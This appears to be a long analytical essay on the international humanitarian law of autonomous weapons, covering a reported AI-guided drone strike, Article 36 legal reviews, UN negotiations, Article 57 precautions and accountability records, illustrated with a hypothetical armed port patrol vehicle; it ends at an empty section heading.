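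Several things remain unconfirmed. The reporters photographed the modules inside two other drones, which had failed to explode in earlier attacks, but the Times article doesn't show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. That drone hit a wall, so the impact doesn't establish what it was aiming at. It may have recognised the tanks and missed, mistaken something else for a tank, or been heading for fixed coordinates. The magazine Outlook India notes that Russia has not publicly confirmed that the drone chose its own target. The findings also come from specialists on one side of the war.

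News reports have been more definite than this evidence allows. The Insider's headline, *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), presents the strike as an established first. But Rzeczpospolita reports that Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, said it would be the first documented case of its kind if the findings were confirmed.

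If the investigators are right about the antenna, the people who launched the drone had no contact with it. They knew which petrol station they had chosen but could not see who was there, call the drone off, or learn from it what it had hit. A flight of 15 km at the Molniya's top speed takes about 11 minutes, long enough for every car at the pumps to leave and others to arrive. The drone also could not have sent back a log, and the explosion probably destroyed any log kept on board.

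### Does jamming make autonomy necessary?

The military case for autonomy is strong. A drone that depends on a radio link may be useless once an enemy jams it, and the link also endangers the drone's operators. The Cipher Brief reports that one Ukrainian brigade lost up to 70% of its drone operators in one week. Flying without a radio link also helps an attacker avoid detection. In Digi24's *O dronă rusă de tip „Molniya”, utilizată în atacul asupra Ucrainei*, Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister, warns that drone detectors no longer protect people from a Russian Molniya drone that has no control antenna. He believes that both sides are in the early stages of testing autonomous target selection in combat.

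But jamming is mainly a reason to let a drone navigate by itself, which is different from letting it choose what to attack. Meduza reports that the two sides have so far used machine vision at scale only for the last part of an attack, after an operator has picked the target. If jamming begins 2 km from the target, a drone flying at 80 km/h needs 90 seconds to finish the approach. The operator's picture is then 90 seconds old at impact, which is still a risk, but a much smaller one than a picture 11 minutes old. Better links are another option. Russian engineers have fitted some Molniyas with Starlink satellite terminals, which, according to Báo Hà Tĩnh, resist jamming better and let operators control the drones from much farther away.

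Letting a weapon choose its own target is easier to defend when there is no time for a person to approve each shot. Ukraine's Octopus interceptor can destroy incoming drones without human approval, and The Cipher Brief argues that requiring approval during a mass attack could lead to more deaths. Outlook India describes other Ukrainian interceptors whose operator still selects the target and gives the order, and the drone then carries out most of the remaining steps.

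The International Committee of the Red Cross wants states to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and to restrict the rest. According to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026), it repeated the call in November 2026, after a UN conference agreed to spend two years developing an international instrument but gave no mandate to negotiate a binding treaty.

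Confining a weapon that nobody can observe makes practical sense because its operator can control it only through the preview and the limits, which work only if the place stays roughly as she expected. A petrol station is a poor choice because strangers come and go all day. Airspace full of incoming attack drones is better, though the Patriot shootdowns show that friendly aircraft can turn up there too.

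Armies fight in towns, where the setting is least predictable, so a force that restricts its drones there may have to send soldiers instead or let some targets go. These drawbacks are a reason to keep looking for ways to restore contact, but a crowded street is still unpredictable. Commanders can reduce the drawbacks by setting an expiry time for each permission, based on how quickly the place changes. A permission might last an hour for an observed patch of open sea but less than a minute for a busy road.

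## Legal review of a weapon before it is fielded

By the time a commander decides how long a drone may attack without contact, her state has already accepted it into service. Most states are legally required to check, before accepting a weapon, whether their forces could use it lawfully. The reviewing lawyers face some of the same questions as the operator, such as what the weapon will do next and whether anyone can stop it, but they have to answer them before the first mission and for every kind of mission the state intends it for.

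### Three rules for attacks

The main rules of IHL on attacks are distinction, proportionality and precautions.

Distinction means that forces may direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives, not at civilians who are taking no direct part in the fighting or at civilian objects such as homes. They also may not fire without aiming at a specific military objective. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, gives the example of a soldier who shoots into dense woodland because she hears rustling. Her attack is probably indiscriminate if the rustling is all she has to go on, but probably not if she is crossing enemy territory and intelligence reports have warned of an attack from those trees.

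Proportionality prohibits an attack on a lawful target if the expected harm to civilians and their property would be excessive compared with the military advantage the attacker anticipates. The rule on precautions requires a commander to do everything feasible to reduce civilian harm, even if that harm would not be excessive. She might wait until a street is empty or choose a smaller warhead, and she must call off the attack if the target turns out to be civilian.

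A reviewer can't apply these rules before an attack is planned, but she can find out whether a weapon would make it harder for commanders to comply with them. For instance, if the weapon doesn't show commanders what it is about to hit, they have little basis for comparing the harm with the advantage.

### Article 36

The duty to review weapons comes from Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. A state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether its use "would, in some or all circumstances, be prohibited" by the international law that binds the state. The state must not field the weapon if every use would be unlawful, and must restrict it to lawful uses if only some would be unlawful. The test concerns normal or expected use, so reviewers don't have to consider every possible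 misuse.

More than 170 states are parties to the Protocol, but Buchan cites a 2019 article that put the number known to review their weapons below 20. Others may do so in secret, since states often classify their reviews. The United States and Israel are not parties, but both carry out reviews. The US Department of Defense treats its reviews as a matter of policy, and the US government denies that Article 36 reflects customary law, which would bind even states that never joined the treaty.

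Buchan argues that states outside the Protocol still have a narrower duty to review weapons, because the Geneva Conventions oblige every party to respect IHL and ensure respect for it. On his reading, these states must review a weapon before fielding it, but not while studying or developing it, and need only check it against IHL. Under Article 36, reviewers must also consider human rights law, environmental law and any other international rules that bind their state.

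A "means" of warfare includes equipment that is not a weapon but directly affects a force's ability to attack. Buchan puts Israel's Lavender and Gospel programs in this category. They suggest people and buildings as targets, which human analysts then check. Parties to the Protocol would therefore have to review such software even if a person makes every final decision. The United States reviews only weapons and weapon systems, so it might not review a similar program unless the program was an integral part of one.

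The Protocol does not specify who should carry out the review, so it could be a standing committee, a single official or even a commander with a legal adviser. Buchan doubts that a commander in the field could properly review a weapon that uses AI, because the work requires engineers and specialists in several areas of law. A state that buys a weapon must also review it itself, and cannot rely on the manufacturer's opinion or another state's.

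Reviewers should start when the state begins to study the weapon, though their first review can be light. Starting early is especially useful for the operator's display, because designers can still add a warning or a stop control. A reviewer who first sees the weapon shortly before delivery may only be able to restrict its use.

### A review from start to finish

Suppose a navy wants a version of the port's patrol vehicles that carries a machine gun and can fire without further approval. The navy intends to use it only against unmanned boats packed with explosives. Article 36 prescribes no method, but a reviewer could take the following steps.

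The reviewer first has to establish what makes up the weapon, including the gun, its ammunition, the sensors, the software version and the data used in training. Buchan writes that reviewers don't have to be engineers, but must understand the training process, the test results and the technical specification well enough to judge them. He treats sensors and software as part of a weapon system when they are critical to an attack. The same reasoning should extend to the operator's display. If the only safeguard against firing at a ferry is that the operator sees a warning and presses "stop", that warning is as critical to the attack as the camera.

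The reviewer should watch some trials from the operator's seat. A manufacturer may describe a vehicle as "operator-supervised" even if it warns the operator only two seconds before it fires. The description would be true, but a reviewer in that seat could tell that nobody has time to use the stop button.

To establish the vehicle's normal use, the reviewer next needs to know where crews will use it, against what, and for how long. Sometimes the intended use itself endangers civilians. Buchan discusses Where's Daddy?, an Israeli system that tracks people to their homes so that forces can strike them there. A reviewer can recognise the clear risk to families and neighbours without examining the software. He thinks the review should require a careful estimate of civilian harm before each attack and prompt commanders to consider a different time or a less destructive weapon.

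The port vehicle may be used in riskier conditions than its manual describes. The manual might specify daylight use at the harbour mouth, but exercise logs, which record the same tasks and limits that the operator sees, could show that crews regularly send it out at night because the day shift already has enough boats. Night patrols would then be part of the expected use, and the reviewer would have to assess them as well.

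**Checking for prohibited effects.** The reviewer first checks whether a treaty bans or restricts the weapon, as is the case for blinding lasers. If none does, the reviewer applies general rules, including the ban on weapons that cause unnecessary suffering. Buchan gives the example of an autonomous incendiary weapon. Incendiary weapons are not generally banned, but because of the injuries they cause, he would have a reviewer permit this one only against unoccupied structures and vehicles.

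Transparency contributes almost nothing to this step. A bullet causes the same wound whatever the operator's screen shows, so the evidence has to come from ballistics and medicine. The display matters only if the reviewer approves the weapon for limited use. For example, an operator who may fire only at empty vehicles needs a way to tell whether a vehicle is empty.

IHL prohibits weapons that users can't aim at a specific military objective, or whose effects they can't limit. For an ordinary gun, the reviewer can study its accuracy and the spread of its shots. The port vehicle selects its own targets, so she also needs to know which boats it will choose and whether the people who launch it can predict its choices.

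Trials can measure how well operators foresee whether the vehicle will fire. Before each trial, a trained operator looks at her normal display and records whether she expects it to fire. The table shows invented results for 200 trials.

| | Vehicle fired | Vehicle held its fire |
|---|---|---|
| Operator expected it to fire | 92 | 14 |
| Operator expected it to hold its fire | 4 | 90 |

She was right in 182 trials, or 91%. In 14 of the 18 errors, the vehicle didn't fire when she expected it to, which could leave the port undefended. In the other four, it fired when she thought it wouldn't, which could kill a fishing crew. She had expected no shot in 94 trials, so she was wrong in about 4% of them, but with so few trials the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 10%. The reviewer would need many more trials with civilian boats present, and would want to know what the four unexpected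 shots had in common.

Testers could also adapt the squad robot experiment's questions about what the machine would do next, as long as they ask trained crews who are also handling their other duties. Good results would show that the people responsible for an attack can foresee some of its effects, which the vehicle's accuracy statistics alone can't show.

Trial results have limits, and AI makes these worse. Buchan lists four problems. Engineers can't always explain why a neural network behaves as it does, so an excellent record at telling civilians from combatants might be "more luck than judgement". Training data may be incomplete or biased. A system that keeps learning may develop new behaviour after the tests. An enemy can tamper with the software or disguise an object, for example by altering a school bus so that the system takes it for a military transport.

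A weapon that has succeeded in thousands of varied trials is unlikely to have done so by luck, but its next mission may still differ from all of them. An operator's display offers little protection against this. If the weapon mistakes a disguised bus for a military transport, the display will probably show a military transport too.

Article 36 covers weapons that are unlawful only in some circumstances, so a review can end in approval with conditions. Buchan expects reviewers to consider strict conditions if engineers can't show that a system is explainable, predictable and secure. Reviewers might allow only defensive use, confine the weapon to stable and predictable surroundings, or require direct human control throughout. If no condition would be adequate, the state can't field the weapon.

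Buchan also imagines an armed vehicle that distinguishes soldiers from civilians well at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but much less well at high speed, on rough ground and in bad weather. He proposes giving commanders a checklist so that they use the vehicle only in suitable conditions. The checklist works only if commanders can tell what the conditions are. The weather where the vehicle is may be worse than at headquarters, or may change after the vehicle has left.

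For the port vehicle, suppose the tests give these results:

- In daylight, with waves below 1 metre, it mistook 1 of 600 crewed boats for an unmanned one.
- At night or in higher waves, it mistook 9 of 150.

The reviewer could restrict use of the gun to daylight and waves below 1 metre. To follow the wave limit, the operator needs a reading of wave height at the vehicle, a warning as it approaches 1 metre, and enough time to respond. A more dependable design would lock the gun automatically above the limit and display that it is locked and why.

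The test report should also use the same terms as the display. Engineers often summarise a classifier's performance in a single accuracy score, which may combine results for ferries and buoys, or for calm days and storms. A reviewer can't base an order on that score. If the report instead gives "one error in 600 crewed boats, in daylight, with waves below 1 metre", she can make those circumstances a condition of use, and an operator can compare that condition with the readings on screen.

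Another kind of condition limits the targets. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) calls for restricting autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. Other objects become military targets only through their use, which can change quickly. A civilian bus may carry troops in the morning and schoolchildren in the afternoon. A weapon that attacks only tanks doesn't need recent information about how its targets are being used, so the restriction is particularly valuable when the operator may lose contact with the weapon. It wouldn't help the port much, because an explosive boat may be a converted fishing boat.

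Article 36 applies to "new" weapons, and states differ on when a modified weapon counts as new. Buchan would require another review after a material change, such as giving software that passively defends a state's own computer networks the ability to attack an enemy's, but not after a change such as making a drone lighter to save fuel. He rejects the view that a weapon needs continuous review throughout its life, which he attributes to the Australian government and to the legal scholars Damian Copeland, Rain Liivoja and Lauren Sanders, who wrote a 2023 article on reviewing autonomous weapons.

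Buchan's rule is easier to apply if it is clear which changes are material. For a learned system, this is hard to judge from the change itself, because a small adjustment to the training data can alter decisions far beyond the cases it was meant to improve. Engineers can test for this by replaying recorded encounters through the old and new software. Suppose the two versions make different decisions in 12 out of 2,000 encounters, and in three of these the new version fires at a crewed boat that the old one did not fire at. Those three cases are reason enough for another review, even if the update improved the vehicle's overall accuracy.

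Operators can help detect changes that a replay misses. If they overruled the vehicle in 2% of encounters before an update and 5% afterwards, its behaviour may have changed, although a busier harbour could also explain the rise. An update can also mislead an experienced crew, who still expect the old behaviour. Repeating the prediction trials would show how much they have to relearn. If the vehicle kept learning during missions, there would be no separate versions to compare, so testers would have to save copies at intervals. The case for continuous review is therefore strongest for weapons that change continuously. For most others, Buchan's rule seems sufficient, provided that every update first goes through a replay.

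### Opaque weapons that pass and transparent ones that fail

The case for using operator transparency in reviews is weaker than the steps above might suggest, because an operator and a reviewer need largely different information. During a mission, the operator needs to know the vehicle's current target, its next action and how to stop it. The reviewer needs a list of the conditions in which the vehicle failed over two years of tests, which the operator has no use for during a mission. The reviewer also has to consider rare cases that no crew has met. A display that showed everything the reviewer needs would overwhelm the operator, so the state needs to keep two sets of records and check that they agree.

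A reliable weapon may well pass legal review even if nobody can see how it works. IHL has no general rule that a weapon's decisions must be explainable. Armed forces have long used missiles and torpedoes that home in on a target by themselves, whose crews can't follow the seeker's processing during the attack. But users must be able to direct such a weapon and limit its effects, which is easier when its task is narrow. Israel's Iron Dome, for example, only intercepts rockets and mortar shells. According to Buchan, the system identifies incoming projectiles, predicts whether they will hit populated areas, allows for falling debris and makes the final decision to engage. Rockets and shells in flight rarely resemble anything civilian. A strong test record is therefore better evidence of how Iron Dome will perform in future than the same record would be for a weapon that has to recognise fighters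 in a street.

Transparency helps with the legal test only when it lets people anticipate and control the effects of an attack, so a weapon with an excellent display can still fail the review. Suppose a drone accurately reports each target it selects, its reasons and its confidence, but selects different targets in repeated tests of the same scene. The operator knows what it is doing but can't foresee what it will do next. Even a perfect forecast wouldn't make the weapon lawful if the operator could see that the drone was about to hit a school but nobody could call it back.

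A persuasive display could make reviews less strict. A reviewer who is uneasy about the port vehicle's errors may approve it because an operator is watching. The operator's error rate then becomes part of the evidence. Suppose the vehicle wrongly selects 20 of every 1,000 crewed boats as targets. If operators stop it as often as Mercado's students rejected wrong plans with the fullest display (81%), about four boats would still be fired on. The true number would probably be higher, because operators at the port would see fewer errors and be less alert. The operator and the vehicle may also make errors at the same time, since glare that disrupts the vehicle's camera also spoils the picture on the operator's screen.

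The remedy is to test the vehicle and its crew together, under a realistic workload and without warning the crew before an error. If the weapon is safe only with an exceptionally alert operator, the reviewer should treat it as unsafe for a twelve-hour watch.

### What national policies require

The most detailed US policy on this subject is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which the department reissued in January 2023. Its central requirement is that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate" or require a person to approve each shot.

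The directive requires an interface that trained operators can easily understand, with feedback on the system's status and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. It also calls for technologies and data sources that are transparent to relevant personnel, who must be able to audit and explain them. A weapon must complete its attacks within the time, area and other limits that the commander and operator intended, or else stop or request further instructions. The department retests systems after changes.

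These requirements match what the port's operator needs fairly well, but a display could meet them without showing her much. "Gun armed, camera working, link good" counts as feedback on status, but it doesn't explain what the vehicle is doing or predict what it will do next. The requirement for explanation applies to "relevant personnel", who might be engineers at a test range. A reviewer who wants the operator to see which boat the vehicle will engage next would have to make that a condition of approval.

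The directive also requires senior officials to approve certain autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, with exemptions for some supervised defensive systems. This approval is separate from the legal review, so a lawful weapon can still be denied approval. The port vehicle might be exempt from senior approval if an operator supervised it, but the lawyers would still have to review it.

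*Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, the British Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy on military AI, requires the relevant people to have an appropriate understanding of AI systems and their outputs, and designers to build in ways of achieving it. This is broader than the US requirement for feedback on status, but vaguer, because it sets no minimum for what an operator must see. The ministry is stricter than Buchan on legal reviews. It said in 2016 that any change in a system's use or capability would lead to a further review. It also reviews equipment bought from abroad, even if another state's armed forces already use it.

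Australia's Department of Defence published a guide in 2024 that extends the legal review of autonomous weapons from the first idea through purchase to use in service. Reviewers can conclude that a weapon is "generally lawful" but attach considerations for its use. According to an expert meeting that the University of Queensland reported on in 2023, users and their legal advisers need to know the operational conditions, command arrangements and threats for which reviewers approved the weapon. Otherwise, they can't tell whether a new mission requires another review or only legal advice. The operator's planning software could store these conditions with the mission objectives and mark a plan that falls outside them, just as it marks a shortfall in gate coverage.

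### What survived in the UN text

National policies bind only the forces that adopt them. International talks on common rules take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. Its expert group on lethal autonomous weapons systems, or LAWS, spent three years drafting "elements" that a future agreement might contain. Several of these covered what operators and commanders can see and understand.

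The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft dated 18 December, said that states should provide "understandable human-machine interfaces" to promote responsibility and reduce unintended attacks. It also covered legal reviews, testing in realistic simulations, automation bias, and limits on targets, time and area. In July 2026 the chair circulated a later draft, which according to the ICRC also required predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability. The ICRC read these requirements together with the draft's ban on using weapons whose effects people can't anticipate and limit. The four requirements indicate how a reviewer could check whether a weapon meets the legal standard set by the ban.

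Some delegations shared this view. In a debate transcribed by the United Nations, one said that predictability, explainability and traceability were the foundations of meaningful human control. It also wanted the text to mention realistic simulations, because tests have to reflect the unpredictability of combat.

The chair presented a further draft on 3 September. According to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), he had removed a paragraph on manufacturing and acquiring unlawful systems because some delegations objected to its treaty-like language. He had also weakened the December draft's requirement that states ensure the relevant people understand a weapon's capabilities, limitations and effects. The new draft required only that such understanding be possible, because the chair said it was hard to ensure.

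This small change matters for operators because a manufacturer can meet the new standard with a thorough manual, even if no crew ever masters it. To meet the old standard, a state would have needed evidence from the crews, such as the prediction trials described above.

The group adopted its report by consensus, officially on Friday 4 September. But the chair had proposed stopping the clock that evening, and Human Rights Watch dates the adoption to the early hours of 5 September. The table compares the earlier drafts with what the chair, delegates and campaigners said about the outcome.

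| Subject | Earlier drafts | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | States should ensure that people understand the weapon and its effects | People must be able to understand its use and anticipated effects |
| Predictability, reliability, explainability, traceability | Required in July 2026 | Removed |
| Mission parameters | The system must not significantly change them without human intervention | A clause on them was in the text hours before adoption |
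| Legal reviews | Required for new systems and after changes with a significant impact | A paragraph on them was in the text hours before adoption |
| Interfaces | States should provide understandable ones | Neither the chair's summary nor Human Rights Watch mentions them |

The wording on understanding comes from the chair's presentation to a preparatory meeting the following week, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. He said it underpinned a broad range of measures to reduce risk. He also mentioned measures on responsibility and accountability, the part of the December draft that contained the interface clause. It is unclear from his summary whether that clause survived.

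According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the final report dropped predictability and the three related terms, along with references to design and development and to ethical considerations. It also refers only to IHL, where earlier drafts covered all international law. The organisation, which campaigns for a treaty, says that Russia and the United States were among the states that insisted on weakening the text. Austria's delegate complained at the preparatory meeting that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute.

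Türkiye accepted, with reservations, the clauses on mission parameters and reviews in a statement on the evening of 4 September, according to another automatic transcript by the United Nations. It understood the first clause to allow a weapon to act autonomously within parameters that a person had already authorised, and the second to require reviews only according to each state's own obligations. Türkiye is not a party to Additional Protocol I, so on its reading the paragraph would not extend Article 36 to it.

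These changes don't affect existing law. A party to the Protocol still has to review the port vehicle, and its reviewer can still demand an explanation if she can't judge the weapon without one. But the deletions make it harder for her to cite an agreed international standard when a manufacturer refuses to provide the records, and traceability is easiest to build in during design.

### The November conference

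The expert group left the next decision to the Convention's review conference, which met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026. By September, 76 states supported negotiations on binding rules, according to Human Rights Watch. They included a majority of the Convention's parties (70 of 128), but the Convention works by consensus, so a single objection can block a decision.

At the preparatory meeting, Russia said that existing law was sufficient and that each state should decide for itself how people control these weapons. Austria wanted negotiations based on the agreed elements, and argued that another round of discussion would not resolve the remaining disputes. The United Kingdom and China welcomed the report and called for a mandate that all parties could accept, without committing themselves to a binding treaty.

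Before the conference, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, relaying a Reuters report, says that around 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, citing Swiss radio and television, reports that some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate" and the conference settled on "develop" instead.

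The expert group now has two years to develop the instrument. Anews reports that the group can also recommend the instrument's legal force, including whether it should become a binding protocol to the Convention. The conference president said the work would clarify which weapons IHL prohibits and which states can regulate. States that wanted explainability and traceability in the text can propose them again, though any state that objected in September can object again.

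## Legal review of each use of a weapon

Forces can use a lawful weapon unlawfully. Suppose the navy's reviewers approve the armed port vehicle for use in daylight, in waves below 1 metre, against unmanned boats carrying explosives. Their approval doesn't settle whether the vehicle may fire on a morning when the fishing fleet is leaving the harbour.

Lawyers review a particular use of a weapon before and after the attack. Beforehand, a legal adviser gives an opinion on the plan and the commander decides. Additional Protocol I requires states to make such advisers available to commanders when necessary, but doesn't give the advisers a veto. Their advice can still change the plan, but they have to rely on forecasts. Afterwards, investigators establish what happened and whether anyone broke the law. They know how the attack ended, so they can easily forget how little the people involved knew.

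*Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) cites the appeal judgment in the case of the Bosnian Serb leader Radovan Karadžić, in which the judges asked whether the attacker could reasonably have believed, from the information available, that an object was in military use. A bare assertion is not enough. In an earlier case about the shelling of Dubrovnik's Old Town, judges looked for credible intelligence that enemy forces were inside the walls and found none. Investigators therefore need evidence of what the attackers could see, as well as of what was there.

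### What Article 57 requires before an attack

Article 57 of the Protocol sets out the precautions an attacker must take. Suppose intelligence suggests that explosive boats will approach the port at dawn. The commander considers stationing an armed vehicle outside the harbour from 07:00 to 09:00. The vehicle could select which unmanned boats to fire at, while an operator would supervise it and could order it to stop.

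| Duty | Commander needs to know | Legal adviser needs to know | Operator needs to know | Useful system reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verify the target | How good the intelligence is | Whether such boats are lawful targets, and how often the vehicle misidentifies boats | Why the vehicle selected this boat | The picture, its age, the features matched and the confidence |
| Choose the means | What else could stop the boats | Whether a less harmful option is feasible | Which options are still open | Forecasts for each option, including rejected ones |
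| Weigh the expected harm | How much the attack would help | Who is likely to be nearby | Who is nearby now | Other boats near the target and in the line of fire |
| Cancel or suspend | When the permission should expire | What change would make the attack unlawful | What has changed, and how long she has | Time until firing, and the state of the link and stop control |

An attacker must do everything feasible to verify the target. Sari divides this into gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding whether the law permits an attack on the target, and confirming that the object in the weapon's sights is the one that people assessed. In NATO, analysts compile a file on the target with help from legal advisers, a headquarters validates the file, the commander approves the attack, and someone identifies the actual object just before the attack. Validation may come weeks before the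 attack, so putting a target on an approved list doesn't complete the duty to verify it. Britain's military manual gives the example of an enemy headquarters that stops being a lawful target once the unit has moved elsewhere.

The port's file would describe only a category, so the adviser can confirm that explosive boats are lawful targets, but nobody can yet confirm that a particular boat is one of them. Confirming this is easier with some weapons than others. Israel's Harpy attacks radars whose signals match a stored library of enemy air-defence systems, so it recognises a target by the same feature that defines the category. Sari contrasts it with an imagined weapon, modelled on Israel's SPICE-250 guided bomb, which searches for vehicles by their learned appearance, and appearance is only a proxy for the legal category. The port vehicle has the same weakness if it classes a boat as unmanned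 because its camera shows nobody on deck, since a fisherman may be asleep below the rail. Its display should read "no person visible" instead of "unmanned", because the camera can support only the first description.

The adviser also has to combine the vehicle's daylight error rate (1 in 600 crewed boats mistaken for unmanned ones) with the morning's traffic. Suppose 300 fishing boats pass the vehicle, along with one explosive boat, which it always recognises:

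`expected false targets = 300 × 1/600 = 0.5`

`share of selected boats that are real targets = 1 / (1 + 0.5) ≈ 67%`

Over many such mornings, a third of the boats it selected would have people on board, despite an error rate below 0.2%. The real figure could be better or worse, because one error in 600 trials is too few for a firm estimate.

States disagree about how sure an attacker must be that a target is lawful. According to Sari, Norway requires this to be more likely than not, while France and Spain require reasonable certainty. Confidence of 67% would meet Norway's standard but probably not that of France and Spain. Sari rejects a fixed threshold because he thinks the certainty needed depends on the military advantage and the danger of a mistake. If he is right, the adviser can't convert the law into one confidence setting for every mission.

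The commander could reduce the risk by waiting until the fleet has passed, or by having the vehicle challenge each boat over a loudspeaker. Such choices fall under the duty to select means and methods that minimise civilian harm. Timing decides the outcome in an example from *The End of the Loop*, by the US Army lawyer Jason DiNapoli (2026), in which an autonomous drone follows enemy fighters through a city. It waits until they reach a quieter street, then fires and kills several civilians, although the fighters would have reached empty ground one block later. DiNapoli treats the attack as lawful but says that a person might have waited. His legal conclusion is doubtful, because Article 57 arguably required the drone to wait if it could do so without losing its target. To judge this, an adviser would need a forecast such as "clear ground in 60 seconds, 5% chance of losing the group".

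Expected harm depends on the actual target and its surroundings, so Sari argues that nobody can finish weighing it against the military advantage until the weapon has selected a target. He considers three responses. The weapon could send its sensor data to people who make the judgement, but this slows the attack. It could make the judgement itself, but current systems aren't sophisticated enough. Or it could hold its fire whenever it detects a risk to civilians, which makes it less useful. The port could use the third option by having the vehicle hold its fire when another boat is within 300 metres of the target or in the line of fire. The commander would still have to assess the military advantage, because sensors can't measure how much the fuel berths matter that week.

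Finally, the attacker must cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that the target isn't a military objective or that the harm would be excessive. This information has to reach someone who can still act on it. If the link fails, nobody ashore can stop the attack, so the vehicle would have to stop it by itself when a person appears on deck or when its permission expires at 09:00.

Sari notes that under Britain's manual, anyone from a commander-in-chief to an individual soldier is responsible for precautions if they have discretion over how to carry out the attack. An operator with 20 seconds and a working stop control has some discretion, but one with two seconds has almost none.

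### Judgement in advance or at the time

People make many of the judgements behind an attack long before it starts. Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* describes human control as a series of decisions made over a weapon's life. Designers choose the training data, the tests and the screen layout. Commanders set the area, the kinds of target and the duration. Operators guide the weapon, observe it and end its attacks, but in some ways they have the least control.

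DiNapoli calls control meaningful if a person can understand and shape a system's outcomes. People can achieve this by designing and testing the system, taking part in its operation, or overseeing it, and less involvement in one requires more in another. He compares this to a father who lets his own child walk ahead because he has taught her to stop at the road, but stays close to a neighbour's child.

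Unlike the father, who knows where the road is, the port vehicle's designers don't know which boats it will meet. Judging in advance works better for the US Army's C-RAM gun. Like Iron Dome, it fires only at incoming rockets and shells, so its programmers could decide years ahead what counts as a threat.

Others hold that the law requires a judgement about the particular target at the time of the attack. Sari cites the legal scholars Eliav Lieblich and Eyal Benvenisti, who conclude that autonomous weapons are unlawful because they can't exercise the necessary discretion. The Red Cross doesn't go that far. In Sari's account, it insists that people make the legal judgements when they activate the weapon, for every strike it might carry out. This explains why it wants tight limits on targets, area and time.

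Sari replies that nobody can classify a boat that hasn't appeared yet. Applied strictly, the Red Cross's rule would therefore prohibit every weapon that selects its own targets, a ban the organisation doesn't propose. Sari would let a machine verify targets if it did so well enough. But if people could feasibly do some of that work with greater confidence, the duty to do everything feasible would require involving them, other things being equal.

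He is persuasive about the timing, but "well enough" depends on conditions that can change after launch. A person or an automatic check has to compare the conditions during the mission with those the designers and the commander assumed. The port's display could show "Waves 0.7 m, limit 1 m. Traffic 150 boats an hour, plan assumed 40." The operator could then see that the adviser's estimate of the risk no longer holds, without verifying every boat herself.

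### What the record should contain

Suppose the commander approves the mission, and at 07:41 the vehicle fires at a fishing boat and kills two people. A useful record would include the following:

| Item | In this case |
|---|---|
| Authorised objective and limits | Protect the fuel berths from unmanned explosive boats, 07:00–09:00, waves below 1 metre |
| System version | The exact software and settings on board |
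| Sensor inputs | The camera and radar data the vehicle used |
| Reported reasons and confidence | "No person visible. Heading for berths. 91%" |
| What the operator's screen showed | Each message and picture, and whether another window covered it |
| Human decisions | Who approved the mission, on what advice, and who sent which order |
| Times | One synchronised clock for the vehicle, the screen and the orders |
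| Outcome | What the shots hit, who was hurt, and how investigators found out |

The vehicle's own log can't replace the record of the screen. The log may show that the vehicle sent a warning, but not that the warning arrived late or appeared behind another window. The record should also include the options the planner rejected, because investigators may need to know whether a safer option was available.

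In the example, the vehicle turned towards the boat at 07:41:20 and sent a warning two seconds later. A window about a radio fault covered the warning until 07:41:46. The vehicle fired at 07:41:50, and the operator ordered it to stop at 07:41:58.

| Question about fault | Commands and positions only | With the display record as well |
|---|---|---|
| Did the vehicle leave its authorised area or hours? | No | No |
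| Did the operator try to stop it? | Yes, 8 seconds too late | Yes, 8 seconds too late |
| Did she have time? | Apparently 30 seconds, from the turn to the shot | 4 seconds, from the visible warning to the shot |
| What did she have reason to believe? | Unknown | She saw "no person visible, 91%" and an unclear picture |
| Why did the vehicle select this boat? | Unknown | Only the reason it reported, which may not be the real one |
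| Was it reasonable to approve the mission? | Unknown | Still unknown without the planning file and traffic forecast |
| Who should have prevented the covered warning? | Nobody knows about it | The fault is clear, but only design and test records show who knew |

If investigators had only the commands and positions, they might conclude that the operator had ignored the vehicle for half a minute. The display record shows that she had not. In another case, it could count against the operator by showing that a person was visible on deck for 20 seconds before she acted. To find out why the vehicle chose the boat, engineers would need to replay the saved sensor data through the same software version, then change one feature at a time. Investigators should also watch the screen recording at its original speed, because a shape that is obviously a person in a frozen, enlarged image may have been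 a few grey pixels to someone who was also answering the radio.

DiNapoli gives an example in which responsibility depends on why an attack went wrong. A commander sends a drone to attack a man aged 30 to 40 in a blue hat, and it kills a civilian. If several men fitted the description, DiNapoli places responsibility mainly on the commander and intelligence staff. If the drone mistook yellow for blue, responsibility may lie with the designers and testers. If the drone could never distinguish the colours and the commander didn't know, perhaps it lies with the people who trained the operators. The drone's flight path could be identical in all three cases. DiNapoli acknowledges in a footnote that responsibility may be hard to determine in practice, and that any thorough assessment starts with traceability and record-keeping.

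Finding who was responsible doesn't necessarily lead to a conviction. To prove a war crime, prosecutors generally have to show intent or knowledge, so a designer's honest mistake may result in compensation or new software instead of a trial.

### The Minab school and approval at high speed

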